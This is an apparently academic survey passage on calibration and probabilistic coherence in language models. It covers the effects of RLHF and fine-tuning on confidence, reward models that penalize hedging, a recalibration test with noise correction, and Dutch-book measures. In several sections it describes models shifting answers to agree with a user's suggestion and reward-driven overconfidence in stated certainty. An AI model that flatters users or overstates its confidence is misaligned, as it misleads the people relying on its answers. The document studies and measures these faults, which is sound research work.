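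Annotators' inconsistency can make the model inconsistent too if it depends on how a request is worded. For example, annotators might favour a refusal under one wording of the reactor request and a helpful reply under the other, and the reward model can learn both preferences. If the favoured reply gets a bonus of one $\beta$ under each wording, the probability of refusal would go from 0.60 to 0.80 under one wording and to 0.36 under the other, as with the user's suggestion.

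Ghafouri and colleagues found some evidence that the inconsistency isn't purely random. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. But they didn't train a model on either version of the data. They also studied ratings of single items, and they acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier and give more stable results.

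### Early measurements of answer probabilities

The oldest evidence fits the sharpening case well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, but they also ran a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model appeared very miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed this across several independent tasks. They point to a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

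If RLHF had scrambled the model's answers, a single temperature adjustment would not have repaired calibration on several tasks. The result doesn't rule out a bonus for agreeing with the user, though, because such a bonus has no effect on test questions in which the user expresses no view. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

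OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training, and it was worse afterwards. The plot is often cited as evidence that RLHF harms calibration, although it shows the effect of all post-training, not just RLHF. Few developers have published anything similar since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, but it means evidence about current models comes mostly from outsiders.

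Later attempts to repair calibration suggest that the distortion isn't uniform. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier repair methods. If RLHF had raised every distribution to the same power, a single temperature would have worked nearly as well. But even a separate temperature for each token preserves the order of the candidate tokens at that position, so it couldn't restore a "yes" that a user's suggestion had turned into a "no".

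Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, investigated which stage of training worsens calibration. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open base model, on instructions paired with example answers. One dataset, Alpaca, contained examples generated by an OpenAI model, and another contained conversations written by volunteers. They measured calibration error on predicting ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

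Fine-tuning on the synthetic data did the most harm, and the harm generally grew with more passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the data lacked variety, since Alpaca's examples were generated from only 175 handwritten tasks. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model for three further passes and found no significant change in the calibration error. They concluded that instruction tuning was mainly responsible and that RLHF after it might do no further harm.

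This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration without any preference data. It is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless, because the RLHF stage used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing parameters and trains a small set of new ones. LoRA had prevented most of the damage in the paper's instruction-tuning experiments. A fair comparison would use full training at both stages, or LoRA at both. The feedback also came from GPT-4, which ranked answers from three models, so the experiment can't show what effect inconsistent human ratings would have.

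### Rewards for confident wording

Stated confidence should be measured separately, because preference training acts on it directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares plain answers with answers that express certainty and answers that hedge. An OpenAssistant reward model scored plain answers 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. In a separate test, people relied on plain answers 86% of the time, those expressing certainty 89%, and hedged answers 10%.

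Emphatic answers scored well below plain ones, so the reward model's scores don't simply rise with confidence, but they clearly penalize hedging. Training a model to maximize such scores would discourage it from expressing doubt even when it was likely to be wrong. In the same work, language models still preferred confident phrases to hedges at the maximum temperature setting. We would expect this if a bonus attaches to the wording, because temperature can't change which of two options is more likely.

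Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the link between reward and stated confidence more directly. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score to each. The reward models consistently rated an answer with high stated confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) above an otherwise identical copy with low confidence (0 to 3), even when the answer was the one people had rejected.

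Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward in two ways. For the first method, they continued training the reward model on examples in which a preferred answer should score higher with high confidence, and a rejected answer should score higher with low confidence. The other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score $\hat{r}$ with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. The adjusted reward is

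$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the signs are reversed. Neither method uses the correct answers. Both rely on the reward model's opinion of quality, so a persuasive but wrong answer would still earn a bonus for confidence.

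They tested these methods on two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of questions. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without written reasoning. The last column is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no better than guessing at telling them apart.

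| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| RLHF with some prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same prompts with the corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| RLHF with the adjusted reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

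The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward model. Correcting it cut the error by almost half, so at least in this setup the biased reward caused much of the overconfidence. But neither correction improved the separation over supervised fine-tuning. They lowered the models' confidence in general without making it a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

The evidence on ordinary RLHF is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration relative to supervised fine-tuning, but in their results for Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. When Mistral-7B answered directly, the error rose in 5 of 6 comparisons, by less than 0.02 each time.

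Changes in accuracy explain much of the apparent conflict. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B with written reasoning went from 54.8% to 73.9% accuracy under ordinary RLHF, while its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If nearly all its bins were overconfident, its average stated confidence rose from about 0.985 to 0.996, and the error fell because the model got more answers right. The rise in confidence is consistent with the shift toward higher stated confidence that Leng and colleagues observed when they compared models before and after preference training, including one pair trained with DPO.

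### Confidence in the model's own answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured answer probabilities again, using more recent open models. They noticed that earlier researchers had tested tuned models only with chat formatting, so the format itself could have caused the calibration error. They ran each base model on MMLU, then its tuned version with the same plain prompt, and then with chat formatting. They calculated calibration error from the probabilities of all four answer options.

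| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the calibration error by 0.131, and chat formatting added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with chat formatting, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the increase in error. The size of the effect varied greatly between developers, and in each family the smaller model ended with the larger error.

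They also showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, confidence in the same answer was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when it appeared in the model's turn, and the calibration error was 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 larger.

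The researchers placed each of the four options, including the wrong ones, in the model's turn one at a time, so the model hadn't chosen any of them. Its confidence therefore rose because of where the text stood in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. That would make sense if the model had chosen the answer, but here the position carried no such information.

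The confidence in the four options should also add up to 100%, since only one can be correct. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answer was in the model's turn, and from 135% to 243% when it was in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, but the totals stay well above 100%.

The same tendency appeared in further tests on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without answer options, though for some models the difference was close to zero. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers that appeared as its own. Sycophancy would produce the opposite, since a model that deferred to users would be more confident in their answers. As in the agreement case, though, the same question and answer receive two different confidence levels, so no single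 correction can make both right.

The experiment doesn't show whether preference training creates this bias. The tuned models had been through several kinds of post-training, and the researchers didn't compare the model's turn with the user's turn in a base model or in a checkpoint from before preference training.

### Partial recovery in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to affect stated confidence differently. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared chat models with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some of the reasoning models had only supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, while others then had reinforcement learning as well. The table compares three models of the same size: Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model; R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning;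 and Skywork-32B, which is the distilled model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Calibration error of stated confidence | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

On GPQA, accuracy rose from 39% for the chat model to 63% and 64% for the reasoning models. Adding the calibration error to accuracy gives an upper bound on average stated confidence of about 0.81 for the chat model and 0.84 and 0.81 for the reasoning models. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from better answers, as it did for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, and there is little sign that stated confidence fell.

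The AIME results are better evidence of a real gain in self-assessment. Skywork-32B was less accurate than the distilled model (51% against 66%) but had a lower calibration error, so its confidence must have been lower too. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.70 for the chat model to 0.81 and then 0.93.

The recovery barely extends to factual questions. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a lower error than its chat counterpart on SimpleQA, 0.324 against 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, and it isn't a direct continuation of that model. Reasoning models also answered "I don't know" far less often. Across two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while its reasoning versions declined 76 and 63. Because Zeng and colleagues calculated the error only on questions that a model attempted, the reasoning models' figures include many questions that the chat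 model declined. This makes their calibration look worse than the chat model's, but failing to decline those questions is also a fault.

### Why the results disagree

Some of these studies measured the probability the model assigned to an answer, while others asked the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) summarises earlier findings that written reasoning damages language models' calibration. These findings seem to contradict the recovery in reasoning models.

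*The Well-Tempered Classifier* describes damage to the model's own distribution over answers, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number. After reasoning to an answer, a model can assign that answer a probability near 1 and still state a confidence of 70%.

The choice of answers to score can matter just as much. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on a four-option exam and claims 85% confidence in whatever answer it sees. Its calibration error is 0.10 if the researcher scores only the answers it chose, but 0.60 if the researcher asks about all four options, because only a quarter of those are correct. This helps explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found very large errors for stated percentages, averaging 0.61 for tuned models in chat format, although some earlier researchers had found stated confidence better calibrated than answer probabilities.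 Their base models also did badly on stated percentages, with an average error of 0.39, so the common finding that base models are well calibrated doesn't apply to stated confidence.

The studies also start from different checkpoints. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with finished models, while Zhu and colleagues began RLHF with a model that instruction tuning had already made overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning could account for all of the damage to calibration in the first comparison and could leave little for RLHF to add in the second. Separating the effects of the two stages requires models trained by different methods on identical data.

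The later steps of the test require more than a single calibration error per model. A researcher also needs the model's accuracy, its average confidence and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured with neutral prompts and again with the user's opinion and the answer's position varied. One correction may remove the error if it has the same shape under all these prompts, but if the shape changes, a correction fitted to neutral prompts will leave part of the error in place.

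## Check whether recalibration removes the contradictions

Once a researcher has measured a model's calibration error, the next step is to correct it and check whether the contradictions in the model's answers disappear. Some of the contradiction that remains will be the noise floor. The rest is the residual contradiction, and only this part suggests that the model's judgements conflict.

### Either fault can occur without the other

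Suppose a model gives each of 100 statements a probability of 0.9 and each statement's negation a probability of 0.1, and 70 of the statements are true. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, so the model is coherent, but it is overconfident by 0.2. Recalibration lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and raises 0.1 to 0.3, and the pairs still add up to 1.

Now suppose a researcher asks another model about 100 statements in two wordings that mean the same thing.

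| Statements | "Is it true that …?" | "How likely is it that …?" | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 90% |
| The other 50 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% |

Both wordings are perfectly calibrated, yet their answers differ by 0.2 on every statement. Recalibration can't remove this difference, because each answer (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) already matches the share of true statements among those that received it. The model apparently uses information under the "How likely" wording that it doesn't use under the other.

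The two averages agree because calibrated answers must be coherent on average, as Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. If every answer is calibrated, the average answers equal the shares of true statements, and those shares obey the rules of probability. We can therefore detect a calibration error from a contradiction between averages without knowing the right answers, but not from a contradiction that cancels out in the averages.

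In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found a calibration error this way. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 test items had exactly one correct label out of three, and they asked about each label in a separate yes/no question. A coherent model's three probabilities of "yes" for an item add up to 1, so they average 1/3 whichever label is correct. Jev's averaged 0.380, so it leaned toward "yes".

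They also asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities for statements and their negations. Each pair should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.122 on average, or 0.054 when excesses and shortfalls could cancel. The two figures would have been equal if every pair had the same excess, which means that much of the contradiction varied from item to item.

### How a calibration error imitates a contradiction

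Sharpening with an exponent of 2 doubles the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of every yes/no answer, which squares the odds. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and a model's underlying probabilities for them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The odds of the most likely outcome are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Squaring them gives 2.25, or a probability of 0.69.

| Outcome | Underlying probability | Three separate yes/no questions | One multiple-choice question |
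|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Least likely | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The separate answers add up to 0.86, but halving their log-odds restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with them the sum of 1.

In the multiple-choice question, sharpening squares the three probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1, so this format can't reveal the fault. It also needs a different correction, because halving the log-odds would give about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.13, which add up to 1.11. The wrong correction can therefore create a contradiction.

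Rescaling the separate answers to add up to 1 isn't enough either. Dividing each by their total, 0.86, gives 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, which are further from the underlying probabilities than the original answers were. Li and colleagues rescaled Jev's yes/no probabilities to add up to 1, and the average distance between those probabilities and its multiple-choice ones hardly changed, going from 0.091 to 0.096.

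Sharpening alone can't break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. For example, doubling the log-odds turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. A bias toward "yes" does break the rule, because if the model multiplies the odds of every "yes" by 1.5, then 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.50, which add up to 1.19.

In the Baikal example, the model gave the statement about the lakes a probability of 0.90 and its negation 0.25. Dividing both odds by 1.73 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16, which add up to 1. A divisor that does this can be found for any single pair, so the result is evidence of a mere calibration error only if the same correction works across many questions that weren't used to choose it.

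### The recalibration test

The test has five steps:

1. Ask logically linked questions, each in a separate conversation.
2. Repeat every question several times in identical words.
3. On other questions with known answers, fit one increasing map from the model's probabilities to the share of statements that are true.
4. Apply the map to the answers to the linked questions and measure the contradictions that remain.
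5. Subtract the noise floor and report the rest as the residual contradiction.

The conversations have to be separate because a model that sees all the candidate answers together can use simple arithmetic to make its probabilities consistent, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use both separate and single conversations in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, and treat consistency within a single conversation as the weaker requirement.

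A simple map has two adjustable numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $c$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + c$$

The slope reverses sharpening, and the offset reverses a lean toward "yes" or "no". A more flexible map can take any increasing shape, but it needs more data. Whichever kind of map is used, the researcher chooses the one that best predicts which statements are true, without looking at the contradictions. A map chosen to minimise contradictions could assign every answer a probability of 0.5, which would satisfy the negation rule but remove all information about which statements are true. Within an answer format, one map should cover all subjects and wordings, because separate maps for each wording could remove the differences that the test is meant to detect.

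A low contradiction score can mislead if the model gives nearly the same probability to every statement. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested whether a model was at least as confident about one step of a two-step question as about the whole. When they asked the model to state its confidence, it broke this rule on 4.9% of questions. When they measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, it broke the rule on 31%. The stated confidences were mostly close to 100%, which left little room for a violation. A report of the test should therefore include how well the recalibrated probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

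### Measuring and subtracting the noise

Li and colleagues measured Jev's noise floor by asking every question twice. For each statement and its negation, they took the absolute difference between the sums from the two passes and divided it by $\sqrt{2}$, because the difference contains noise from both passes. The noise floor was 0.013, while the sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Averaging the two passes lowered the 0.064 only to 0.063, so noise explains little of Jev's incoherence.

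Subtracting 0.013 from 0.064 directly would remove too much. When noise is independent of the lasting contradiction, their squares add up, not their sizes. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses a correction that takes this into account. Adapted to identical repeats, it is

$$R = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{v}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the residual contradiction, $n$ is the number of linked sets of questions, and $\bar{v}_i$ is the violation in set $i$ after recalibration, averaged over $k$ repeats. For a statement and its negation, the violation is the sum of the two probabilities minus 1. The violation has variance $\sigma^2$ between repeats, so its average over $k$ repeats has variance $\sigma^2/k$.

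For example, suppose the average squared violation is 0.0100 over three repeats, and the standard deviation between repeats is 0.12. Noise accounts for $0.12^2/3 = 0.0048$ of that average, so $R = \sqrt{0.0100 - 0.0048} \approx 0.07$. The researcher should measure the noise after applying the map, because a map that stretches the probabilities also stretches the noise.

The correction can reveal differences between models that otherwise look alike. Potash compared direct probability estimates with estimates the same model built up case by case. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After the correction, GLM's gap fell to 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40.

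In these figures, differences between three wordings of a question count as noise, which suits Potash's purpose. A researcher testing for frame dependence would subtract part of the effect that way, so they have to estimate noise by repeating the question in identical words.

### A contradiction that survives

A bonus for agreeing with the user leaves contradictions that no single recalibration map can remove. Suppose a model's calibrated probability of "yes" is 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88, each for a third of the questions. The prompt explains that the user is guessing at random, but the model still multiplies the odds of "yes" by 2.72 if the user suggests yes and divides them by 2.72 if the user suggests no.

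| Calibrated probability | User suggests yes | User suggests no | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An answer of 0.27 can come from 0.12 when the user suggests yes or from 0.50 when the user suggests no. Across both cases, 31% of the statements are true, so the best recalibration map changes 0.27 to 0.31. By the same reasoning, it changes 0.73 to 0.69. The answers as a whole are then perfectly calibrated, but the average gap falls only from 0.30 to 0.25.

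A correction that accounts for the user's suggestion would remove the gap. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that pass probability estimates to one another. The agents were generally miscalibrated and also tended to follow the previous message. Ordinary recalibration recovered part of the lost performance, while a map that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of it. Such a correction could be useful in a product, but it wouldn't show that the contradiction is only a matter of scale, because it works only by cancelling the effect of the suggestion.

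Matta and colleagues provide some evidence that calibration and contradictions can change separately in real models. When they told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212. The average gap between its confidence in two-step questions and the product of its confidence in the steps also fell, from 0.244 to 0.144. But its sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. Step-by-step reasoning can change the model's judgements, whereas a fitted map changes only the numbers, so this experiment doesn't test recalibration.

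### Altered wordings must carry no evidence

A user's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer, so a contradiction that remains after recalibration counts as a fault only if the altered part of the prompt has no bearing on the facts. Assigning the user's suggestions by coin flip removes any link between suggestion and truth in the test data, but the model may have learned from other text that people's suggestions tend to be informed, and nothing in the prompt indicates that these are random. The prompt should therefore state that the suggestion is random, or the researcher should vary something plainly irrelevant, such as the order of two options.

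Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, added short notes to requests for forecasts of stock returns. In one, the person asking mentions having had coffee that morning, which is irrelevant to the stock. In another, the person feels optimistic about the stock, and Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that this optimism might have some basis. A model could then reasonably change its forecast, so comparing answers with and without an informative note is not a suitable test of coherence. Answers to linked questions should still be consistent with each other if every question includes the same note. For example, the optimistic note may raise the probability of a gain, but it should lower the probability of no gain by the same amount.

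A base model may fail such a comparison because it predicts text accurately. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers a body of text by two authors, one who always asserts a statement and one who always denies it. They write equal amounts, and each has a recognisable style. If a passage in the first author's style comes from that author 70% of the time, a perfect predictor gives the statement a probability of 0.7 in that style and 0.3 in the other author's style.

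Both numbers are correct as predictions about text, because style is evidence about the author. But when a user chooses the style of a question, the style carries no evidence about the statement, so the 0.4 gap between the predictor's two numbers is a contradiction. More data or a larger network wouldn't remove the gap, because the best possible prediction of the text has it too. In this case, the frame dependence exists before any preference training.

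### The Dutch-book measure

Answers to different kinds of linked questions can break different probability rules, so the violations are hard to combine. A Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, puts them on one scale. The method treats the model's probabilities as prices for hypothetical bets. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6, we assume it would buy or sell for 0.60 a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

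Filbry and colleagues give the simplest case. An agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. It pays 0.60 and 0.50 for tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs. It spends 1.10 in total and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whichever outcome occurs.

For larger sets of questions, let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. An opponent buys $b_i$ tickets on each event, with negative numbers for sales. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee when the stakes total at most 1:

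$$G = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\; \min_{j}\;\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the opponent's profit in outcome $j$, and the minimum is the profit in the opponent's worst outcome. To solve this, a researcher finds the largest number $t$ for which some allowed stakes give the opponent a profit of at least $t$ in every outcome. All the conditions are linear in the stakes, so standard linear-programming software finds the exact solution. If $G$ is zero, the answers are coherent.

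In one of Andrews and Sarkar's more extreme cases, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The two parts add up to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the whole. The opponent buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. If the move is small, the opponent's payout on one part equals what it owes on the whole. If the move is large, no ticket pays. The opponent keeps 0.0111 in both cases.

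$G$ also measures how much the answers must change to become coherent: at least one must change by $G$ or more, and none has to change by more than $G$. For the three sharpened answers of 0.69, 0.16 and 0.01, $G$ is 0.047, because adding 0.047 to each brings the sum to 1. Halving their log-odds, which reverses the sharpening, reduces $G$ to zero.

$G$ can't shrink as a researcher adds events, so two checkpoints are comparable only on the same questions. The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly, with twenty unrelated statements allowing more than a million combinations of true and false. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers usually check small groups of statements, but a score of zero on every pair doesn't rule out a contradiction among three.

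The size of a Dutch book isn't a measure of calibration error. Kato gives an example in which a model's probability for a statement is always 0 or 1, while its probability for the negation is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The average distance from coherence is 3/16, but the answers prove an average calibration error of only 1/16. Reporting the distance as miscalibration would therefore overstate what the answers prove by a factor of three.

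### Why incoherent forecasts score worse

We saw with the Brier score that for any incoherent pair of probabilities, some coherent pair scores better whatever the facts are. The result holds for many other scores. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability $p$ expects the best score only by reporting $p$. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by $-\log p$ when an event they gave probability $p$ happens.

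*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) contains the general theorem that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) lists the theorem's conditions as a finite number of outcomes, a strictly proper and continuous scoring rule, and a total score that is the sum of the scores for the separate events. Later work extended the theorem to scoring rules that are not additive.

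For the Brier score, the better forecast is the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Dragonevskiy shows that moving to it improves the score by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. For the three sharpened answers, the nearest coherent set is 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, and the improvement is $3 \times 0.047^2$, or about 0.007.

These are still not the underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If those were calibrated, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

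| Forecast | Probabilities | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpened | 0.69, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.577 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.571 |
| Recalibrated | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.540 |

Forcing the answers to be coherent gains 0.007, while recalibration gains 0.037 and also makes them coherent. The improvement guaranteed by the theorem may be small. Making the answers coherent before the test would also hide the contradictions the researcher wants to measure.

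Training a model to be coherent has a similar risk. When Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that searched for Dutch books, half the runs in the first experiment settled on uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term fixed this. In a later experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence, but it was nearly certain of most of its answers.

### Incoherence from sampling

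Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, propose a way in which coherent underlying probabilities could produce incoherent answers. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. One of them is

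$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The answers deviated systematically from zero. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero, while those with more added terms came out too high, by an amount that grew with the imbalance. People show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

To explain human judgements, psychologists have suggested that people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and mix in a prior that pulls the estimate toward one half. Suppose someone's underlying probability is $\theta$, and the person draws $N$ samples and adds $m$ imaginary cases of "yes" and $m$ of "no". The average judgement is then

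$$\frac{N\theta + m}{N + 2m}$$

With ten samples and one imaginary case of each kind, underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.583, 0.333 and 0.167, which add up to 1.083. The probabilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1, because moving both toward one half raises one as much as it lowers the other.

In this account, the average judgement is an increasing function of the underlying probability. If the underlying probabilities are calibrated, a single map therefore removes the contradictions and leaves only noise. The variance of repeated judgements is $N\theta(1-\theta)/(N+2m)^2$, which is highest when $\theta$ is one half. Zhu and Griffiths found roughly this pattern when they gave each model the same prompt five times. A noise floor measured on easy questions, where the answers lie near 0 or 1, would therefore be too low for uncertain questions.

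The evidence for the sampling account is limited. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that another theory, in which random errors distort each sample, fits their data about equally well. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce nonzero values for the expressions with more added than subtracted terms. Li and colleagues' findings only partly fit the account. Jev's separate probabilities for three labels added up to 1.14, and the account does predict a sum above 1. But Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation also added up to more than 1, by 0.054 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's answer probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71, the opposite of what the account predicts.

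Zhu and Griffiths suspect that the pattern comes from next-word prediction. If so, it would start in pretraining, but they didn't compare models before and after preference training.

### "Incoherence" as a share of error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, "incoherence" has a different meaning. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its typical answer, and variance is the scatter around that answer. Their measure, which they call error-incoherence, is

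$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

On a yes/no question whose correct answer is yes, with each "yes" scored as 1 and each "no" as 0, a model that is right in 6 of 10 attempts has an average of 0.6. Its squared bias is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, its variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and its error-incoherence is $0.24/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6$. A model that is right in 9 of 10 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that is always wrong has an error-incoherence of 0. On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so a high value doesn't mean that a model performs badly. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they report that different versions give similar results.

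The measure requires correct answers, whereas checking coherence as this test defines it doesn't. The measure also counts variation between attempts, which the recalibration test subtracts as noise. A model that gave the statement about Baikal 0.90 and its negation 0.25 on every attempt would have no variance, so the measure wouldn't detect its contradiction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were still much more erratic than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

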